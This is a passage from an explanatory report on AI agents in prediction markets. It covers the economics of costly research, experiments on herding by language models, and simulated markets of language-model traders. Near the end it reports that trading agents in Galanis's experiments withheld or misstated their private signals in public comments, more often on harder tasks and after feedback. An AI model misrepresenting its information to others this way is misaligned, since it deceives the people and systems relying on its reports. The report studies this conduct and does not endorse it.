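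The price still ends at 0.60 that day, and it starts moving sooner. The harm comes on the next question, when she skips the research. The agent then has nobody to trade ahead of, and the price stays at 0.50. The market's sponsor could give her a reason to do the research again by doubling b, which would raise her share to 1.02 but also double the sponsor's largest possible loss, to 138.6.

Other kinds of agent leave her with very different rewards:

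| What the agent does | Researcher's expected profit | Does research costing 1 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 2.01 | Yes |
| Buys to 0.55 ahead of her | 0.51 | No |
| Trades first on the same evidence | 0 | No |
| Trades first on separate evidence of equal strength | 1.93 | Yes |
| Pushes the price to 0.65 after she has finished, and she sells it back down to 0.60 | 2.55 | Yes |

The last row shows momentum trading, which means buying because the price has been rising. If a momentum trader buys while she is still buying, it takes part of her profit, just as a front-runner does. If it buys after she has finished, it pushes the price too high, and she can profit at its expense by correcting the price, provided she is still watching. Momentum traders are easy to make. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained one by adding a reward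 bonus for holding a position in the direction of recent price moves. It traded on recorded cryptocurrency prices that its own orders could not change, so the experiment cannot show how such an agent affects prices.

In the fourth row, separate evidence means a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the agent's. If an agent trades before the researcher on different information, she loses almost none of her reward, because her findings still move the price nearly as far as they would have without the agent. She loses all of it if the agent traded on the same information, but in that case the price already contains what she knows.

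### Who pays for the research

If a price conveyed everything that every trader had found out, anyone could learn it by looking at the price, and nobody would pay to do research. But if nobody did any research, the price would convey nothing, and the first person to do some would make a profit. Because neither situation can last, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that when information is costly, prices can reveal only part of it.

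In their model, identical traders can either pay c to learn something about what a share will be worth, or pay nothing and read the price. The supply of shares also varies at random, so someone who sees a high price cannot tell whether it reflects good news or scarcity. Economists call this random variation noise.

When few traders do research, the price reveals little and research pays well. Each extra researcher lowers the reward for two reasons. The findings show up more strongly in the price, where everyone else gets them free, and there are fewer uninformed traders for each researcher to profit from. Traders keep switching from one option to the other until both leave them equally well off, counting the cost of research. That happens when

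$$\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{research})} = e^{2ac}$$

where u is what the share will pay and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who only reads the price with the uncertainty of someone who has done the research. If 2ac is 0.4, price-readers face 49 per cent more variance than researchers. If research becomes half as expensive, the figure falls to 22 per cent.

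This condition does not depend on the amount of noise. More random trading makes the price less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, so more people do it. Grossman and Stiglitz found that the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the price as informative as before. With no noise, the market has no stable state if research is cheap enough to be worth doing when nobody else does it. Dow and Gorton explain in a survey that economists avoided this problem by adding "noise traders" to their models, meaning people who trade for reasons other than information. In a prediction market, many of them are betting for fun.

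*The Value of Information* (2026) shows that in a standard family of trading models, the total value of information to informed traders equals what noise traders expect to lose, so those losses pay for research. Copying can therefore hurt a market indirectly. If noise traders such as casual bettors hand their money to agents that accept the market price, they stop losing, and there is less money to reward research. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, some researchers would then leave, but the price would stay as informative as before until no noise trading remained.

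Whether the paradox holds depends on the market. An LMSR market can reveal everything traders know and still pay for research, because the sponsor covers the cost and the first trader to bring a piece of evidence collects the reward. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) drops Grossman and Stiglitz's assumption that a trader's appetite for risk does not depend on wealth. It finds that if richer traders accept larger risks, prices combine traders' signals imperfectly even without noise, so research keeps some value.

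### Cheaper research and cheaper imitation

AI makes research cheaper. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, as the cost of research falls, more traders do research and the price reveals more of what they find. This is the optimists' case, and it is even stronger in scoring-rule markets, where a small fall in cost can be enough to make a failing market work. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that once the market works, it is more accurate than a poll of the same traders, whatever beliefs they start from.

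If research is cheap enough, every trader does it, they all reach the same view, and little trading takes place. Grossman and Stiglitz expected very informative markets to be thin for this reason.

AI also makes imitation easier. Anyone could always read the price for free, but an agent can also study the pattern of individual orders and work out more of what the researchers know. Grossman and Stiglitz did not model this, but their condition still applies if imitators see both the price and the orders. Traders stop switching between research and imitation when imitators are as uncertain as price-readers used to be, because the cost of research alone fixes that level. When imitation improves, some researchers therefore quit until the imitators are no better informed than before. People who see only the price know no more than the imitators, so the price can be at most as informative as it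 was, and will usually be less.

Stiglitz drew a similar conclusion about high-speed trading in shares. In *Tapping the Brakes* (2014), he wrote that algorithms that read order flow were "stealing the information rents" of people who had paid for research. He expected this to reduce research and make prices reflect the real economy less well. He also expected researchers to spend money disguising their orders, or to move their trading to private venues.

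Disguising trades may protect researchers better than Stiglitz assumed. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, modelled a market in which some traders know nothing except roughly what the researchers bought or sold in the previous period. Unless that knowledge is very vague, researchers protect themselves by adding random amounts to their orders. The followers then trade partly on the random amounts, and a researcher can profit from this because only she knows which part of her order was random. With one researcher and ten followers, more precise information about her orders lowered the followers' profits and raised hers, but with two followers it raised theirs and lowered hers. When Yang and Zhu set the model to resemble US shares, followers earned 0.05 to 0.30 per cent of small investors' trading volume, and researchers earned 0.70 to 0.80 per cent.

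The effect on the accuracy of prices was also ambiguous, and field studies of algorithmic trading have found mixed results. But the researchers in Yang and Zhu's model get their information free, so the model cannot show how many would give up research if they had to pay for it. Researchers also need other people's orders to disguise their own, and there are few of these when only three people are trading a minor contract.

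### Which research gets cheaper

Agents mostly reduce the work of reading public information. They help much less with visiting a supplier or getting a regulator's staff to talk. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a share market in which every investor sees the same public record and has one private clue, such as news of strong orders at a supplier. An investor's trade responds to the clue in proportion to β/(γv), where β is how far the clue shifts the forecast, v is the remaining uncertainty and γ is the investor's dislike of risk. A more capable algorithm finds more in the public record, including some of what the clue would reveal, so β falls. It also reduces v, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proved that the first effect is larger when the algorithm is first deployed, so investors respond less to their clues, provided the clues concern the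 same underlying conditions that drive the payoff.

In Shimao's worked example, the precision with which the price reveals private news falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, then to 2.07 once investors retrain their forecasts on the new prices. Investors who never bought the better algorithm can cause much of the second fall, because they also learn from the prices it has changed.

The same trades pass the algorithm's analysis on to people who could not have done it themselves. In a numerical version of the market, as advanced AI spread, the information in the price beyond the best public analysis fell by about 13 per cent, while what a less capable observer could learn from the price rose by about 36 per cent. Markets of trained neural networks showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a fall of 6.8 per cent for advanced observers and a rise of 12.4 per cent for limited ones.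 In those markets, the benefit of upgrading to the better algorithm also fell by 44 per cent as others adopted it. Grossman and Stiglitz's logic also applies to computing power, because traders have less reason to use it to repeat an analysis that the price already reflects.

Shimao's evidence from real language models is more limited. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol received the same anonymous company data and a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings result. Across 50 cases that included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6 per cent less in response to the private estimate. That fits the theory, but the difference is small and nobody traded on the forecasts.

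How much profit a researcher loses to agents in a prediction market depends on how much the researcher's findings overlap with what agents can read. Suppose the public filings on a merger move the right estimate five points from 0.50, up or down with equal chance. A visit to the regulator's staff would move it another five points either way, and the visitor would also learn what the filings contain. In an LMSR market with b = 100 where nobody has read the filings, the visitor earns 1.01 on average. Once agents have read them and moved the price, the visitor earns 0.51.

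The effect of the agents then depends on what the visit costs:

- If it costs less than 0.51, somebody still makes it, and the final price is the same with or without agents.
- If it costs between 0.51 and 1.01, the agents' reading puts an end to it. The price stops at 0.55 or 0.45 when it would have gone on to the better estimate.
- If it costs more than 1.01, nobody was making it anyway. The price would have stayed at 0.50, and the agents have improved it.

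The third case is the one optimists have in mind, and it probably covers many questions that hardly anyone trades on, such as those in Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets. The second case is more likely on questions where someone was already paying to gather information and the profit barely covered the cost.

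## Laboratory experiments on following the crowd

In a live market, it is hard to tell whether someone who buys after six other purchases is copying the earlier buyers or has read the same news. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the private signals and can see when a participant ignores one. Economists have run such experiments on people since the 1990s, and researchers now repeat them with language models. The results look contradictory, because language models copied others much less than finance professionals did in a trading game but much more than people did when choosing songs.

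### Guessing an urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested cascade theory with a game. The experimenter chose one of two urns out of the players' sight. Each player in turn privately saw a ball drawn from it, which gave a clue to the urn, and then announced a guess to the others. Correct guesses earned money. In most rounds where the early guesses clearly favored one urn, later players guessed it too, as the theory predicts.

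Later experiments cast doubt on whether players make those choices by calculating the odds, as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained players' choices much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 people and found that fewer than one in ten could make the necessary deductions. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that players who stick to their own signal help everyone behind them, because their guesses reveal what they saw. Later players in a human queue therefore keep getting some new evidence even after most people have begun to follow the crowd.

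Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve gave language models a game with the same structure. An asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and eight traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each trader has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone sees the earlier trades. In this version the price stays at 50, so buying amounts to guessing that the asset is worth 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro were tested separately, with one model playing all eight traders in each game.

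The models followed their own signals in 99.7 per cent of decisions and never joined a herd, although herding would have been profitable in 38 per cent of cases. For example, after two purchases and no sales, a trader with an unfavourable signal should still value the asset at 70 and buy. A trader who follows the signal and sells at 50 expects to lose 20.

This stubbornness hurts the trader but helps anyone watching. If all eight traders follow their signals, an observer who goes by the majority of trades is wrong 12.6 per cent of the time. If they follow the crowd whenever doing so benefits them, the observer is wrong about 17 per cent of the time, and adding hundreds of traders would hardly lower that rate. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents will herd if they update their beliefs as ideal statisticians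 would. Hansen and Lee's models avoided herding because they made little use of the earlier trades.

### Revising an estimate

On a forecasting site, a forecaster can move their number part of the way towards everyone else's. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of such changes in 2011 by letting people see others' estimates of a quantity and revise their own. The estimates moved closer together, but the crowd as a whole became no more accurate.

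For example, suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 120 and 180. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 90, 100, 120 and 130. The mean is 110 both times. The average squared error of the individuals always equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their guesses, so here it falls from 100 + 2,100 to 100 + 250. The guesses are much closer to the truth on average, but only because their spread is smaller. On a forecasting site, individual scores would improve and the forecasts would appear to agree, but the aggregate would be exactly as wrong as before. Anyone who read the spread as a measure of doubt would become more confident even though the aggregate was no more accurate.

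Other experiments on people found that seeing others' estimates can help. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) reports gains in collective accuracy, though it measures accuracy differently from the studies that found no gains. Whether influence helps seems to depend largely on where the crowd starts. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) builds on Lorenz's work with a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on the crowd's initial diversity and its distance from the truth. If most people start with the same bias, influence draws the rest towards it, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*.

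Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on the distribution of initial estimates and on how centralised the influence is. A published consensus is about as centralised as influence can be, because everyone sees the same number.

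The closest AI match to Lorenz's experiment is in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* by Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026). They showed three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks and asked how many there were. When each model saw the other two models' estimates and answered again, accuracy improved slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Accuracy improved more when the three models had a short chat and tried to agree on a number. The squared error on a logarithmic scale was 0.195 for the average of each group's three initial estimates and 0.164 for the number the group agreed on.

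Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking. The experimenters attribute the benefit of talking in mixed groups to differences between the models, and copies differ little. Gemini's own estimates were more accurate than those of the mixed groups. But Gemini was the weakest of the three models when the same researchers had them review scientific papers and look for sabotage by an AI agent, so it would have been hard to know beforehand which model to trust with the jars.

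Models' answers can also converge without contact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) measured how far the spread of opinions shrank over ten rounds in 108 group runs, each matched with a run in which the agents answered alone. In the solo runs, the spread fell by 44 per cent, nearly all of it between the first and second answers. In the group runs, it fell by 70 to 86 per cent, depending on which agents could see each other. More than half of the narrowing would therefore have happened without influence, but without the solo runs all of it would have looked like copying. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), by contrast, agents barely changed their private numerical estimates during discussion.

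### When everyone sees the same mistake

When a consensus is out of date or wrong, everybody who looks at it sees the same error. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) compared shared errors with separate ones in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. In their experiment, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw an exact thermometer, although the instructions said it might not be exact. From the second round, they also saw their group's earlier estimates.

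In some groups, each person saw the others' estimates with a separate random error added. In other groups, the error was added before the estimate was displayed, so several people could see the same wrong number. Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature. Their members gave the other estimates no extra weight, but shared errors did not cancel out as separate ones did. In a group of four, shared errors contribute three times as much variance to the group's average as separate errors of the same size.

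GPT agents playing the same game became less confident when the estimates they saw were noisy, but shared errors misled them less than they misled people. As in Hansen and Lee's game, each agent had explicit evidence of its own that it could rely on.

### Trading at a moving price

Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment is closer to a prediction market. They recruited 32 finance professionals in London and divided them into four groups of eight. The asset and signals were the ones Hansen and Lee later used. A computer changed the price after each trade, following Avery and Zemsky's model. Before each trade, every participant chose one action for a favourable signal and one for an unfavourable signal. The computer then picked a participant, revealed that person's signal and carried out the matching choice. This design exposes copying even when the signal agrees with the crowd, because someone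 who would buy whichever signal they received is ignoring it.

Participants traded under two pricing rules. Under the fast rule, every trader had a signal and the price adjusted fully to each trade, so the best choice was always to follow one's own signal. Under the slow rule, the computer set the price as if there were only a 15 per cent chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value. It therefore treated most trades as noise and barely moved the price. Traders with a signal knew that something had happened, so herding after a run of purchases could be profitable, as in Avery and Zemsky's model.

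Hansen and Lee ran both versions with the same four models, using instructions modelled on those given to the professionals. Their table of results compares the two groups, here in percentages of decisions:

| Choice | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on a good signal, sells on a bad one | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follows one signal, sits out on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
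| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Sits out on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |

Hansen and Lee put the rate of cascades at around 20 per cent among the professionals and 0 to 9 per cent among the models. If people who would have sat out whatever their signal are included, the professionals ignored their signals in 31 per cent of decisions under the fast price and 29 per cent under the slow one.

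The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Under the fast price, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 per cent of decisions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 37 per cent, less often than the professionals. Each model made about 256 pairs of choices, but in only four sessions, each with a single asset value, so the effective sample is smaller. All four models are now well behind the best available.

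### Independence that loses information

The models' written explanations show why they copied so little. In nearly two-thirds of them, the model valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Llama 3, the exception, rarely did this. Whenever the price is between 30 and 70, a trader using these values buys on good signals and sells on bad ones, which Hansen and Lee count as rational. The slow price stayed near 50, so the models scored 97 per cent.

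Outside that range the calculation goes wrong. With the price at 15.52, one agent said it would buy even on an unfavourable signal, because the asset was worth 30. But the price was low because other traders had acted on unfavourable signals. If the price reflected their evidence correctly, one more unfavourable signal should have lowered the agent's estimate to about 7. Every cascade trade the models made under the fast price was contrarian in this way.

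If every trader reasoned this way and the asset was really worth 100, the first favourable signal would raise the price from 50 to 70. The price would stop there, because a trader with another favourable signal would also value the asset at 70 and see no profit in buying. An unfavourable signal would bring it back to 50. The price would move among 30, 50 and 70 for as long as trading continued, even if thousands of signals pointed to 100. It would never reflect more than one signal's worth of evidence, even though no trader copied another.

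Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, also found that models trading with one another were more restrained than people and produced much smaller price bubbles than human markets do.

### Telling the models to herd

Hansen and Lee then tried to make the models herd. Neither asking them to maximise profit nor changing the payoff to a million pounds for each unit of the game's currency had much effect. The results were also similar whether a model played a professional trader, a robo-adviser or an ordinary person driven partly by greed and fear.

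Telling the models directly whenever the best choice was to follow the herd regardless of the signal did increase herding. Under the slow price, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 97 to 19 per cent, and the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions. Their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Nova Pro never herded under the slow price, even with the hint.

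A trading firm could not write such a hint for a real market, because it would need to know how much evidence lay behind each earlier trade. The result still shows that the models' independence depends on their instructions. It also shows how an agent can profit while depriving a market of information. In a market that reacts slowly, the agent earns more by buying with the crowd, and its purchases then reveal nothing about its own signal.

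### Swapping the colours

In the original game, the favourable signal was white and the unfavourable one blue. Hansen and Lee replaced them with green and red, and the average results hardly changed. When they swapped the two colours, so that red was favourable, the share of fully rational decisions under the fast price fell to 20 per cent, and in a quarter of all decisions the models traded against both signals.

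All those errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision backwards. Llama 3 sometimes bought on green although the instructions said green was bad news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors are a clear case of correlated error, because a thousand traders running on it would all have sold on good news at the same moment without any herding.

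### Choosing songs by popularity

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts designed the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, to study how a song's popularity makes it more popular. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned each visitor to one of nine separate copies of the site, called worlds. Visitors to one world couldn't see what others had chosen, while visitors to the other eight saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

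The experimenters did this twice, once with weak influence, where the songs appeared in random order with their download counts, and once with strong influence, where the most downloaded songs came first. In both cases popularity became more unequal than in the independent world, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds. Good songs still tended to recover from a bad start.

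Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent received a persona with a favourite kind of music. The agent picked four titles, read their lyrics, and said which songs it would recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and 720 agents chose in each of 16 worlds with visible recommendation counts, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models.

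Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the agents strayed from independent judgment by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the songs' shares of recommendations and their shares in the independent world. The same measure gives a trader's expected profit in an LMSR market. Under weak influence, the models diverged on average about nine times as far as people did, and under strong influence about four times as far.

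The results were also less predictable than for people, meaning that popularity differed more from world to world. Models that reason at length before answering were modestly less predictable than people, and the others were more than twice as unpredictable as people. A few reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

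The choices of the first 30 agents in a world had a lasting effect. The table gives the correlation between songs' popularity under strong influence and their popularity in the independent world, and the correlation between the choices of the first 30 agents and those of later agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices | Match with first 30 |
|---|---|---|
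| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The gap between the columns is better evidence of copying than a high number in the last column alone, because 30 copies of a model share most of their tastes with the next 690, and those shared tastes could produce a high number without any copying. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the final ranking had almost no relation to the model's preferences when it chose alone.

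### Capability and self-correction

Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general index of AI capability diverged less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, but GPT-5 nano, a much smaller reasoning model, did not.

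The researchers also checked whether popularity moved back towards independent judgment over time. They split each world's history in half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds, and under strong influence the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among the models, the match did not improve consistently, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

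A simple model shows why early choices can last so long. Suppose each new choice follows the current popularity shares with probability s, and otherwise reflects the chooser's own taste. If a song begins with more than its deserved share, the excess shrinks on average in proportion to

$$n^{-(1-s)}$$

where n is the number of choices so far. Between the 30th choice and the 720th, the excess shrinks to about a fifth of its size if half of all choices follow the counts. If nine in ten do, nearly three-quarters of it is still there. The crowd recovers eventually unless everyone follows, but a forecasting question may close long before then. Hashemi and colleagues also caution that their models might have corrected themselves in longer runs.

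The comparison with people is rough. People listened to recordings by real bands and chose how many to try, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to pick four. Each population of agents consisted of a single model. People also tended to choose from the top of a list even when its order was random, so part of their apparent herding under strong influence may have been a preference for the top of the page. Most of the models showed little such preference, which probably makes them look better in the comparison than they should.

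### Why models ignored trades and followed counts

Hansen and Lee's models gave too little attention to others, and Hashemi's gave too much. A moving price can discourage herding, because each purchase makes the next one more expensive and copying soon stops being profitable, whereas a song does not become more expensive to recommend as it grows popular. But Hansen and Lee's models also followed their own signals when the price was fixed at 50 and herding would have been profitable, so a moving price cannot be what kept them independent.

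The private evidence differed much more. Hansen and Lee told each agent that its signal was right 70 per cent of the time, which the models could turn directly into an estimate of 70 or 30. An agent choosing songs had only titles to go on when it picked four of the 48. The recommendation count was probably the best evidence it had about the other 44, since earlier agents had read some of the lyrics. Following the count was reasonable up to a point, but those agents had followed the counts too, so it overstated how many of them had judged a song on its merits.

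The results for other tasks fit this explanation. The GPT agents that resisted shared errors had a thermometer to read, while the models that moved towards one another's estimates of the disks could only guess from a photograph. Agents also diverged less from independent judgment when they could read more for themselves. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, although part of this drop may be because 12 choices spread over more songs than four.

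Feedback also makes a small tendency to copy matter more. Each of Hansen and Lee's sessions had only eight trades. In the song experiment, each recommendation changed the counts shown to up to 719 later agents, so a bias barely noticeable in eight decisions could determine which songs won. The two experiments also used different models and prompts. Neither varied only how explicit the private evidence was, which would be the cleanest way to test whether that explains the different results.

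An AI forecaster researching a merger is in some ways closer to the agent choosing songs. Nobody tells it that its reading of the court filings is right, say, 70 per cent of the time, but it can quickly look up the consensus, which is a precise number.

### Agents that read one another's reasons

Hashemi's results suggest that copying will fade as models improve, but a May 2026 position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, suggests otherwise. In its experiments, four agents playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate decided in turn whether to approve a loan. Each read the decisions and reasons of the agents before it. The experimenters ran 5,760 invented loan applications through chains of these agents, trying all 24 orders of the four roles where computing costs allowed.

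Small models agreed with one another about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of earlier errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 per cent of earlier errors. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that larger models write more convincing reasons, which makes it harder for the next agent to disagree.

Four copies of a strong model might agree without copying each other because they all read the same application correctly. The effect of speaking order is better evidence of copying. Among the largest models, the approval rate still varied by at least 14 percentage points depending on the order in which the roles spoke. If all four agents nearly always agree, this difference must come mostly from whoever spoke first.

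The conflict with Hashemi's results on capability may be smaller than it looks. The largest models in the loan experiment were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The agents also saw different kinds of information. A recommendation count gives a model no argument to consider, while a written explanation may be worth following because it is right. A more capable model could plausibly be better at discounting the count but more easily persuaded by a fluent explanation. If so, a forecaster that reads other agents' reasoning would need different safeguards from one that sees only a price.

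### Forecasting the World Cup

The tasks with urns, jars, songs and loans have little in common with forecasting next month's inflation. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues came closest to real forecasting when they had their three small models predict the 2026 football World Cup. The models predicted the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches, answering before each round began. They knew only the teams' names and what they had learned in training, which ended at least four months before the draw for the tournament.

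Groups that discussed their forecasts had better Brier scores than the average of independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of Polymarket's prices, although the prices reflected a year of results and injuries that the models had never seen. With only 44 events, of which the market's favourite won 35, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in skill.

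The models never saw Polymarket's prices, so they could not copy them. In every other experiment described here, the experimenters either supplied the evidence or asked about something other than an uncertain future event. None of these experiments shows what a model does when it has researched a real question, reached its own estimate and then sees a market price that differs from it. The model must then judge whether the price already reflects what it found. No participant in these games had to make that judgment about evidence it had gathered itself.

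## Simulated markets of language-model traders

Researchers have let language models trade with one another and set the price. In two of these experiments, prices went wrong for reasons other than copying. Galanis gave each of three agents a different piece of the answer and tested whether trading combined them. Begin and colleagues ran up to 40 copies of one model on the same quiz questions and measured how much the extra copies added. Both experiments used Hanson's LMSR with b = 100, as in the earlier examples.

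### Reading a signal from a price

Galanis had the agents bet on whether a fictional company would report profits above 1 million. The answer depended on whether its sales had reached a target in each of three countries, A, B and C. Sales in each country were equally likely to have reached or missed the target, independently of the others. Three agents started with £1,000 each and traded one to three times in a fixed order. The prompt listed every earlier trade and showed how far purchases of various sizes would move the price, so the agents did not have to calculate the market maker's prices themselves.

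In the easiest version, a "yes" contract pays 1 if at least two of three countries passed, and each agent knows the result for one country. Suppose the price opens at 0.50 and agent A knows that country A passed. The chance that at least one of the other two also passed is 0.75, so A buys 110 contracts, which raises the price to 0.75. If country A had failed, both of the others would have had to pass, and A would have pushed the price down to 0.25. Anyone who follows this reasoning can work out A's result from the price. Agent B, who knows that country B passed, can then count two passes and buys until the price is close to 1. If country B had failed, the outcome would have depended on country C, so B would have moved the price back to 0.50 and left the final move to agent C, who knows that result.

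In the medium and hard versions, the contract pays only if all three countries passed. The medium version is easier because country C failed, so agent C knows the answer without looking at the price. In the hard version all three passed, and agent C has to infer from the two earlier trades that countries A and B passed.

The hardest version is a form of the logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. Each agent is told the results for the other two countries but not for its own, and the contract pays if exactly two countries passed. All three passed, so the contract is worth nothing. Given two passes, each agent initially estimates a 0.50 chance that the contract will pay.

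To solve the puzzle, agents must notice trades that did not happen. If agent A had seen two failures, it would have known that the contract was worthless and moved the price to 0. A leaves the price at 0.50, so countries B and C did not both fail. If country C had failed, agent B would therefore have concluded that its own country passed. Since B can also see country A's result, it would have known the contract's value and moved the price to 0 or 1. B also leaves the price at 0.50, so country C must have passed. Agent C can then conclude that all three countries passed and sell until the price is close to 0.

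All four contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that rational traders will reach the right price in every version.

### Right prices and bad reasoning

In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams each had three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The median final price of the winning contract was close to 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard one, and 0.50, or chance level, in the hardest.

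The median squared error of the final price was 0.007, but the mean was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored. The mean was much higher because some markets ended with prices close to certainty on the wrong answer. More capable teams had fewer such markets, but their typical market was no more accurate. People also struggle with this kind of task. Page and Siemroth, whom Galanis cites, analysed 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information.

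One easy market shows how a price can be right even when the agents misread it. The first agent correctly worked out that the probability was 0.75. It then bought 534 contracts, raising the price to 0.995, and wrote in its private notes that this price was "still below my true belief". The purchase cost £465 and had an expected payout of £400, for an expected loss of about £65. Buying 110 contracts would have given it an expected profit of £13.

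The other two agents also had good news, and each bought 500 more contracts. The second agent paid £499.52 for contracts that could pay at most £500. On its next turn, the first agent noted that the others might have had good news or become overconfident because of its own large purchase, and it kept its estimate at 0.75. It should have been certain by then, because an agent with bad news would have pushed the price back down.

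The price of almost exactly 1 was correct partly by luck. Each version of the experiment used one fixed set of results. In every run of the easy version, all three countries had passed, so an agent that bought far too much on good news still reached the right price. The experiment did not include a case where the first agent overbuys and the other two have bad news.

With such mistakes, the agent that traded first lost about £58 on average and the second lost about £100, while the third made about £20. If all three had traded perfectly, each would have made money on average.

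### Comments, longer markets and feedback

Theory predicts that public comments, extra rounds and advice to plan ahead make no difference, because rational traders will reach the right price without them. None of the three made a detectable difference in Galanis's experiment, even though the agents were not reaching the right price. The experiment could have detected a change in the average error as small as 7 per cent of its standard deviation. The result for comments is the most surprising, because three honest comments would have settled the question in any of these markets.

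The agents' public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes 83.5. They withheld or misstated their signals more often in the harder versions, and were most forthcoming in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds after which a market could end. The first two agents were no more honest than usual on their last turn, when revealing a signal could no longer hurt them. Galanis takes this as evidence that they were not planning ahead.

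Feedback did not make prices more accurate either. In another 1,728 markets, the same models read a summary of the first results before trading, including the finding that comments had no effect on accuracy. The agents concealed or misstated their signals more often than in the first group. This second group ran later and without random assignment, so comparing it with the first group gives weaker evidence than comparisons within the first group.

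### Stronger models hedge

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows where prices ended, as a percentage of markets. The remaining markets finished in between.

| Version and date | Within 0.1 of the truth | Within 0.1 of 0.50 | Within 0.1 of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, January | 68.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Easy, April | 80.6 | 0 | 0 |
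| Medium, January | 69.3 | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| Medium, April | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, January | 44.0 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Hard, April | 51.4 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Hardest, January | 18.7 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Hardest, April | 16.7 | 66.0 | 10.4 |

The newer models did better in the first three versions. In the hardest version, they found the answer no more often than the older ones, but far fewer markets ended confidently wrong, and two-thirds finished near 0.50. The four most capable teams from January had already shown the same pattern.

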